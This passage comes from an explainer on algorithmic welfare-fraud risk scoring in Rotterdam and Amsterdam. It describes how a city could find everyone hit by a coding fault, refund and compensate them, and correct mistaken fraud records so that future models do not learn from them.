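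After a successful appeal, the city should therefore check whether the same fault affected anyone else. Rotterdam's model, for example, stored each person's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group. Correcting the code for one person who complained would have left it in everyone else's records. With complete logs, a city could find everyone affected, recalculate their scores and contact those it should not have selected, without waiting for them to appeal.

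The city can then return any money it wrongly withheld, with compensation for costs such as late rent. It can't undo a home visit, but it can apologise and correct the person's file. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained their models on past investigations, so if a city leaves a mistaken finding of fraud in its records, its next model may learn to flag similar people.
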